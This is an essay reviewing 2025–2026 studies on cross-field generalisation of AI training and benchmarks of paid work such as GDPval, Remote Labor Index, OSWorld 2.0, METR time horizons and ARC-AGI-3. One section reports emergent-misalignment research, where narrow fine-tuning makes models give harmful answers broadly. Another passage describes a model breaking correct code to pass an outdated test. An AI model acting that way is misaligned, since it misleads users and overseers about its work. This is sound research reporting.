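Researchers favour mathematics for these experiments because its answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examine how training a model on mathematics alone affects its other skills. They started with a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family that had so far been trained only to predict text. They trained two versions on the same problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked solutions from a larger model.

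| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

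Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, while imitation lowered several. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models with strong mathematics scores. In most of them, the gains had not carried over to other fields. The exceptions had mainly been trained with reinforcement learning.

The rise in programming from 29.7 to 40.6 is more convincing than the larger gain in planning, because imitation did not produce it. The original model had no instruction tuning, so its 10.7 in planning may partly reflect answers in the wrong form, which both methods would have corrected. Huan and colleagues think imitation does harm because it shifts the model's internal representations further, but their measurements support this only in part. On the tests that need little reasoning, where the two versions' scores differ most, the average shift was 38.2 for imitation and 36.9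 for reinforcement learning.

Other studies agree that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation, but they find smaller benefits. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more balanced set of skills but brought limited gains in other fields. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models improved on unfamiliar mathematics but only marginally on programming and science, and the larger ones became worse at logic puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised the average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 but made programming worse. Mathematics training has therefore helped programming in one experiment, hardly affected it in another and harmed it in a third. These studies used different starting models and data, and mathematics training is not a dependable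 way to produce broad skill if such details determine whether it helps or harms other fields.

The evidence for training in other fields and testing on mathematics looks better at first. Models in *When Domains Interact* (2026) improved at mathematics whichever of four fields they trained on. *LegalOne* (2026), on a family of legal models, reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone unexpectedly improved general reasoning. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 percent, although the models improved little at the games.

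But mathematics may be a poor test of transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, an effect that was much weaker in other families of models. *LegalOne* and *When Domains Interact* both start from Qwen models. If random rewards can raise a mathematics score, a rise after legal training might not come from anything the model learned about legal reasoning. The pattern isn't universal either. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed minimum levels of accuracy, finds that mathematics was the best field to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other fields.

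### Fields that need their own examples

Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 problems from each of six fields, trained a separate copy of a model on each set, and tested every copy on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other fields, but scores in logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) improved mainly after training on problems from the same field. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

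Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three fields are common in the models' original training text, so almost any later training elicits the knowledge, while the others are rarer, so the model has to acquire the skill from training that covers them. This fits the results, but they inferred how common each field was rather than counting. Difficulty also played a part, because training on other fields helped more on the easier mathematics and programming tests than on the harder ones.

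Scores differed most on logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-weight models whose reinforcement learning had concentrated on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6. A model of the same size trained on all six fields, including puzzles of this kind, scored 39.4. At 32 billion weights, the mathematics-focused models scored 0.5 and 1.2 and the model trained on all six fields scored 45.2, so a larger model did not make up for the missing examples.

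### Generalist agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, acting and then reading the result. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt at a general agent. It used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned largely by imitating recorded behaviour on about 600 tasks, so it could do many things mostly because it had been trained on many things. Its successors usually start from a language model, which has already learned something about shops, kitchens and office files, and are then trained further in simulated environments.

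In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each model in one of five environments, such as an online shop, a search engine or a simulated household, and tested it in all five. The 7-billion-weight model gained an average of about 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. Gains in the other environments were larger when they were similar to the training environment. For example, training with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

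Training in one environment could also hurt performance in another. A simple grid world listed the valid actions at every step. A model trained there came to rely on the list, and its score on a shopping task fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

A gain of 3 points would still be valuable if it held across hundreds of fields, but it may not hold. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different model and four environments. In their main comparison, training in each environment lowered the success rate in all three of the others. For example, training in the household environment raised success there by 60.6 points but cut success in a simulated laboratory from 18 to 10 percent, although the two involve similar tasks.

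Preparing a model with examples from one field reduced how much skill it lost there when it later trained on another. Liu and colleagues prepared one starting model with examples of shopping, household and laboratory tasks, but none from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After training on Sokoban, this model's success at shopping fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent, while the unprepared model's fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent. The preparation did not prevent losses in Sokoban, which it had left out. After training on shopping, the prepared model's success at Sokoban fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent, while the unprepared model's stayed at about 12.5 percent.

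The best evidence for transfer between dissimilar kinds of work comes from Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, and then tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks that involve repairing real software projects. Training raised its success rate from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed and, judging by the totals, failed about 35 that the original had solved.

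The trained model's working habits changed more than its success rate. It ran formal tests in 73 percent of its attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code. It was less likely to violate one requirement while fixing something else. When the original model planned a student's courses, it correctly ruled out a first-year course, then chose that course later while repairing an overloaded semester. In a programming task, it wrote correct code and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes. Checking one's work and keeping track of the goal are useful in any long task, so these habits could plausibly carry over to other fields.

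Ritchie and colleagues did only one training run, however, and did not train a comparison model on software tasks. Before reinforcement learning, their model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the better habits may have come from imitating Kimi, whatever the tasks were about.

Training in one field also seems to improve professional writing in others. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved by 7.4 points on finance tasks, 5.6 on legal ones and 13.2 on chemistry. The overall gain on the finance and legal test was 6.6 points, but only 1.2 when the model was trained with a simpler version of the scoring method.

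### When bad behaviour spreads

The effects of training can also spread in ways developers do not want. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) in one narrow area makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on insecure code. It also reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

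*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes this effect as robust across model families and sizes, though researchers still dispute its cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues find in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that narrow fine-tuning made a model misaligned by activating a persona, a character that the model could already adopt. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning while blocking a small set of internal signals linked to the persona, the figure fell to zero. Blocking random signals instead left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona signals to a model that had not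 been fine-tuned this way made it misaligned too. Amodei similarly describes the later stages of training as mostly selecting among personas that the model learned from human writing.

Good behaviour can also transfer between fields. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved results on medical tests, most clearly in factual accuracy and avoiding errors. Some of the training prompts concerned health, but a check for their influence still suggested transfer.

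Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that narrow training can have wide effects, but weaker evidence that skill spreads, because a model can become reckless or careful in every field without learning anything new. The office experiment is consistent with this, since the clearest changes were in how the model worked. Working habits seem to transfer between fields more readily than subject content does, which would explain why careful habits carried over from office work to software while training on mathematics barely helped with logic-grid puzzles.

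### Can developers close the gaps one by one?

If breadth depends heavily on coverage, developers can make a model broader by adding whatever is missing. Amodei says they do this, and that "pretty much every such weakness gets addressed quickly", often within a few months.

The experiments support the basic method. Practice in the simulated shop raised the success rate of Xi and colleagues' model from 28.6 to 86.5 percent, and success on logic-grid puzzles rose from near zero to about 40 percent once a training set included them. The side effects look manageable. The losses that Liu and colleagues found came from training in one environment at a time, but a developer can mix old and new tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that a simple mixture of all six fields did about as well in each field as specialised training, and sometimes better. In Xi and colleagues' study, a model that learned the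 shop and then a crafting game kept almost all of its shopping skill.

Repairs are often partial, though. After training on 363 office tasks, Ritchie and colleagues' model solved 27.5 percent of 40 similar held-out tasks, up from 10 percent. Cheng and colleagues included ARC-AGI puzzles in their training data, but their two models still scored only 3.3 and 7.6 percent on that test. These models were small by 2026 standards, so the scores show the method's limits only at that size.

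A model also needs some initial success before reinforcement learning can help. In the simulated laboratory, Liu and colleagues' original model still scored near zero after extensive training, so they had to show it expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Ritchie and colleagues began with imitation for the same reason. If a model always fails at a task, the developer needs demonstrations from a person or another model that can already do it.

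Amodei's timescale depends mainly on how fast people can build the tasks. Cheng and colleagues' full training runs took about three days each on 160 chips. By contrast, every office task in Ritchie and colleagues' collection needed a program to check the final state of its files and services. Liu and colleagues say that realistic simulators are costly, and sometimes infeasible when the software is proprietary. Repairs should therefore come fastest in fields with many customers and clear results.

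More examples may not close some gaps. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot store what it learns on the job, and training it on more tasks does not change that. This is a clear exception to "every such weakness", and people remember Amodei's own example of badly drawn hands partly because the problem went away. A fair test would list all the weaknesses that users reported after one release and count how many remained a few months later.

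His claim thus holds fairly well for common tasks with checkable results. It implies that a model could become useful in nearly every occupation while remaining poor at learning anything new, because people at the developer notice its failures, write the tasks and run the training. Amodei's side can reply that an employer pays for finished work and has little reason to care whether the skill came from insight or from a thousand examples.

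That reply is weaker for procedures that are private or new, where Chollet's objection is strongest. The model can still read a company's manual if the request includes it, and careful working habits will help it follow the instructions. But if the manual is wrong or the staff never wrote the procedure down, the model has to work out the task itself, and its training on other fields will not supply the missing details.

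## Performance across different kinds of paid work

A model can do well on tests in many fields and still fail to produce work that a customer would pay for. Test questions usually supply everything needed for the answer, whereas a paid job may require a set of matching files, some idea of what the client will like, and an hour navigating a badly designed website. Since 2025, several groups have tested models on work of this kind. The best results range from zero to 74 percent, mostly because the groups chose different fields and defined success differently.

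### Office work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, covers an unusually wide range of occupations. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those where at least 60 percent of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, modelling them on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to combine two investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

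For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work better or equally good. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first round, 47.6 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026, winning 60 percent of its comparisons and tying 14 percent. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the human professionals would score 57 percent, not 50, with the same share of ties.

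Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 percent of the time, so a single verdict is unreliable, though an average over hundreds is more reliable. The blinding was also imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A more serious limitation is that the request contains all the context a worker needs, and performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues left some out. They also excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

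Models most often lost to the experts because they did not fully follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. A prompt telling it to check its files, partly by viewing them as images, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, so some of its gap with the experts came from failing to check its work rather than from a lack of knowledge.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It uses 240 finished projects, most bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and the average price was $633.

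An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept its work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed about 94 percent of the time, but nearly every project fails, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree on 95 percent of them.

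The best agent at the launch in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because the American government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish.

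Part of the rise came from better working conditions. The original agents had one hour per project and, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a budget of $30. In the July tests, an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, had a budget of $150. But better conditions cannot explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the evaluators had already extended the time limit and installed more software.

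Among the earlier agents' failures, 46 percent involved amateurish quality, 36 percent incomplete work and 18 percent faulty files, with some projects failing in more than one way. Newer failures can be harder to spot. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to come from was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. The judge ranked the models correctly but overrated the new ones, which is a reason for caution about any test of complex work that only an AI grades.

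### Why the two tests disagree

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 71 percent of its GDPval comparisons but completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It ran at a lower reasoning setting on the freelance projects, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Agents do no worse on long projects than on short ones within the Remote Labor Index, so length does not explain the difference in results between the two tests, even though the index's projects take people about four times as long. Agents may finish digital art that would take a person hours but be unable to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Missing context does not explain the difference either, because both tests give the agent everything it needs.

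The kind of output probably matters most. GDPval tasks mostly end in text, spreadsheets or slides, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly end in visual or audio work. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker at such work than at text. The few early successes on the index only partly fit this explanation. They included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval tasks, but also sound effects and logos, for which the agents had special tools. For other design work, the agents had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop, so some failures may be due to the tools.

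The choice of projects widened the gap, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, and programming is one of the things models do best. The standards also differ. A GDPval judge only has to prefer one document to another, so a flawed report can beat a duller one, whereas a freelance client may reject a video for a single obvious fault.

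A third test, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, suggests that agents also do worse when they have to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, as its tasks require. The tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, take a professional about two hours and mostly need a written answer. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, far below the GDPval figure. However, Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the score does not measure the success rate on ordinary legal or financial work.

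### Partial and complete work on a computer

Much office work consists of moving information between programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Trained annotators devised around 90 percent of them from online discussions, tutorials and their own work experience. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old web portal. It must read the policy, match receipts to bank charges, find an employee number in an earlier report, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim.

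A program compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and an AI judge contributes about 12 percent of the total score. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6 percent of the tasks in full and earning 54.8 percent when partial credit counted. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent and earned 49.5 percent. On the tasks it failed to finish, Opus 4.8 earned about 43 percent of the credit on average. Partial work may still save time on some tasks, such as writing a report, but on others, such as filing an expense claim, it may only create more work for someone else.

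In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These appear to be partial scores, so they do not show that full completion rose from 20.6 to 72.6 percent in three months.

On OSWorld, agents failed by dropping constraints, missing messages, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping final checks. They rarely failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 percent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Task length affected success, unlike in the Remote Labor Index, plausibly because a long OSWorld task has more steps that depend on earlier ones. Opus 4.8 succeeded in about one in five attempts. Each attempt cost about $72, which is what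 a worker paid $45 an hour would earn in the median task time.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tries to put such results on one scale. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The calculation has four steps:

1. People do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The original set ran from one second to 16 hours and consisted of software and research work.
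2. The model attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))), where P is the chance of success and t is the human time.
4. The fitted value of h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 for the original set. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

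This slope also shows what happens when an employer wants more than an even chance. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so β·log₂(h/t) has to equal ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, which makes the task about five times shorter. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
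| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The 99 percent figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on the far end of the curve and on the curve's shape. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has pointed out that if a task is a chain of steps and any of them can go wrong, the success rate should fall exponentially with the task's length. The same model would then have an 80 percent horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 9 minutes. Either way, a 10-hour horizon is useful where someone can easily check the result and try again, but much less useful where an unnoticed mistake is expensive.

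From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) obtained the same 196 days when it combined its older estimates with a revised set of tasks. The strongest models now succeed on most of the longest tasks in the set, so the results no longer clearly show the limits of their ability. METR cautions that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

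METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as a day's work by an experienced employee. A closer comparison is a new hire or an outside contractor, who also lacks knowledge of the firm.

### Which fields lag

In 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains using published scores from nine benchmarks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the horizons of the best models ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

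If two fields improve at the same rate, the one that lags stays a fixed time behind. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or roughly two years at four months per doubling. On these figures, AI would reach a given level in software about two years before it did in comparable screen work, and driving could fall further behind each year. This qualifies the economic argument that AI can affect many sectors at once.

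Later results offer some support. According to Epoch AI, the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40 percent on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. In 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on a later version. Many of the early failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which developers could fix. The 2026 results on longer tasks show that the field had not fully caught up.

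METR calls its individual estimates noisy. It had very few fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. For some benchmarks it had only overall scores and had to assume the slope of 0.6. Benchmarks also tend to cover tasks that are easy to run and score, which developers can easily train on. The method assumes that longer tasks are harder. This was not true of the freelance projects or the questions about videos, so no single horizon can describe a model's ability across all paid work.

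### Research without a fixed answer

A field may look nearly automated because the test covers only the part that a program can score. This can matter a great deal in computer-science research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

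The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, and then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, all unsuccessfully, and wrote a paper arguing that the method it was looking for could not exist. It still had 110 hours left. When their own reviews repeatedly recommended rejection, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half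 of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Conference reviewing is known to be inconsistent, but these scores were too low to be borderline, and many of the agents' own criticisms matched the human ones. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in about two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

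OpenAI's figures for its own staff show a similar division within one occupation. They appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and its staff may have changed what they delegated as the agents improved.

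Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, using 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met on average 65 percent of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Although these were the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, neither met the standard that Epoch sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

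### Scores by field

The percentages below measure different things, so a higher number in one row does not show that models are better at that kind of work.

| Kind of work | Measure | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks in 44 occupations (GDPval) | Work as good as an expert's, or better | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Freelance projects, largely multimedia (Remote Labor Index) | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
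| Long tasks across computer programs (OSWorld 2.0) | Tasks completed in full | 20.6% (June 2026) | No comparable later score |
| Banking, consulting and corporate law (APEX-Agents) | Score on a rubric, graded by AI | – | 30% (February 2026) |
| AI research tasks of 2–4 hours at OpenAI | Tasks completed | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (reported November 2026) |
| Open-ended AI research (Kirgis and colleagues) | Papers the original authors would accept | 0 of 2 (mid-2026) | – |
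| Work at a research institute (Hong and colleagues) | Share of grading criteria met | – | 65% (October 2026) |

Where a test has two comparable scores, the later one is much higher. Breadth is improving too, in that progress extends beyond programming and written documents. But how much work AI systems can reliably finish still varies greatly by field.

### The work these studies leave out

Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, out of somewhat more than $10 trillion in total American wages. Even the broadest of these tests therefore leaves out over 70 percent of American paid work, measured by wages. Much of that is physical work, but some is digital work in smaller or lower-paid occupations. The Remote Labor Index covers 36 percent of Upwork's categories, and Upwork lists only certain kinds of job. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most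 common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the benchmarks it compared.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models pay for themselves. Its test covers 11 of these fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent in November 2026. This choice of fields may suit an investor, but the test cannot show whether a model is competent across the economy.

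The tests also leave out parts of the jobs they do cover. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give an agent one set of instructions and collect one set of results, so the agent never asks the client a question, negotiates a deadline or revises a draft after a complaint. OSWorld 2.0 provides a simulated user who can answer questions, but only 6 of its 108 tasks test whether the agent knows when to ask.

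## Tasks on which current systems still fall short

Critics who doubt that AI is general say that models fail at unfamiliar tasks, do not learn from their own work, can do little in the physical world, and have gaps too irregular to predict. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. During 2026, the evidence changed most on unfamiliar tasks.

### Games without instructions

The third version of Chollet's test of learning efficiency consists of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable objects, so what a model has learned from text should help it little. Later levels of each game combine ideas from earlier ones. The Foundation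 published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people finished. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that some untrained people solved each one. A typical person might not be able to solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level it finishes, the system earns (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it took and h is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25 percent. The run ends at five times h, so a finished level earns at least 4 percent. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one-fifteenth of the total and the last for five-fifteenths.

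The best model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the Foundation's April revision. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games. A system could earn 0.50 percent there by finishing the first level of about four games at human speed and failing everything else. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Tested | Model keeps only its own notes | Model also keeps its private reasoning |
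|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (easier public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With its private reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation recalls expecting that efficiency would still separate people from AI even after AI could finish the games, an expectation that held for about six months.

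Astra used moves efficiently, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which much real work lacks. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Practice on similar games could also have helped. The Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colours, although the request did not mention it. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, train a model on the solutions and so remove much of the need to adapt. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones by design, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

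### Does ability supplied by a harness count?

Astra's two scores come from the same weights and differ because of the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. The Foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Foundation's "provider adapter" uses features of OpenAI's service to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense the record when it gets long.

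In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* about the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. On the public games, changing both settings raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output by a factor of six. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

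It seems fair to credit the model with its results under these settings. The settings contain no knowledge of the games, OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The harness does not explain the whole gain, because Sol had the same kind of help and reached only 38.3 percent on easier games, whereas Astra finished nearly all the private ones.

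Other harnesses are weaker evidence of general ability. Researchers tuned one to a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another, so much of the ability came from the harness's engineers. A reasonable test of a harness is whether it helps with tasks its builders have never seen.

By that standard, a claim about another harness is hard to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the harness, far above the model's official 30.16 percent. If the harness really contains nothing specific to the games, the July model already had most of the necessary ability.

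The Foundation's standard harness is still worth keeping because it allows fair comparisons between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The comparable rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

The dispute matters less for the economic argument than for the definition of AGI, because customers use a model together with a harness, and a developer can copy both as files. But if every field needed its own carefully built harness, the model would be less general than it looked.

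### Rules that contradict common sense

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent evidence on unfamiliar tasks. It contains 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch, rather than working hard, leads to promotion. The player tries each game five or ten times and can learn from earlier attempts.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
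|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The best person reached a higher peak score than any model, but Opus 5.5 and Astra had higher average scores. Li and colleagues chose the best people by their peak scores, which favours people in the peak comparison. On this evidence, the strongest models can handle new rules about as well as capable human players, at least when the game is presented as text.

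When playing games, people tried more varied sequences of actions and recovered more often from setbacks than models, which tended to stop exploring once a strategy partly worked. In a game about running a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, and left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents also tended to settle too early.

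### Pictures and keeping track

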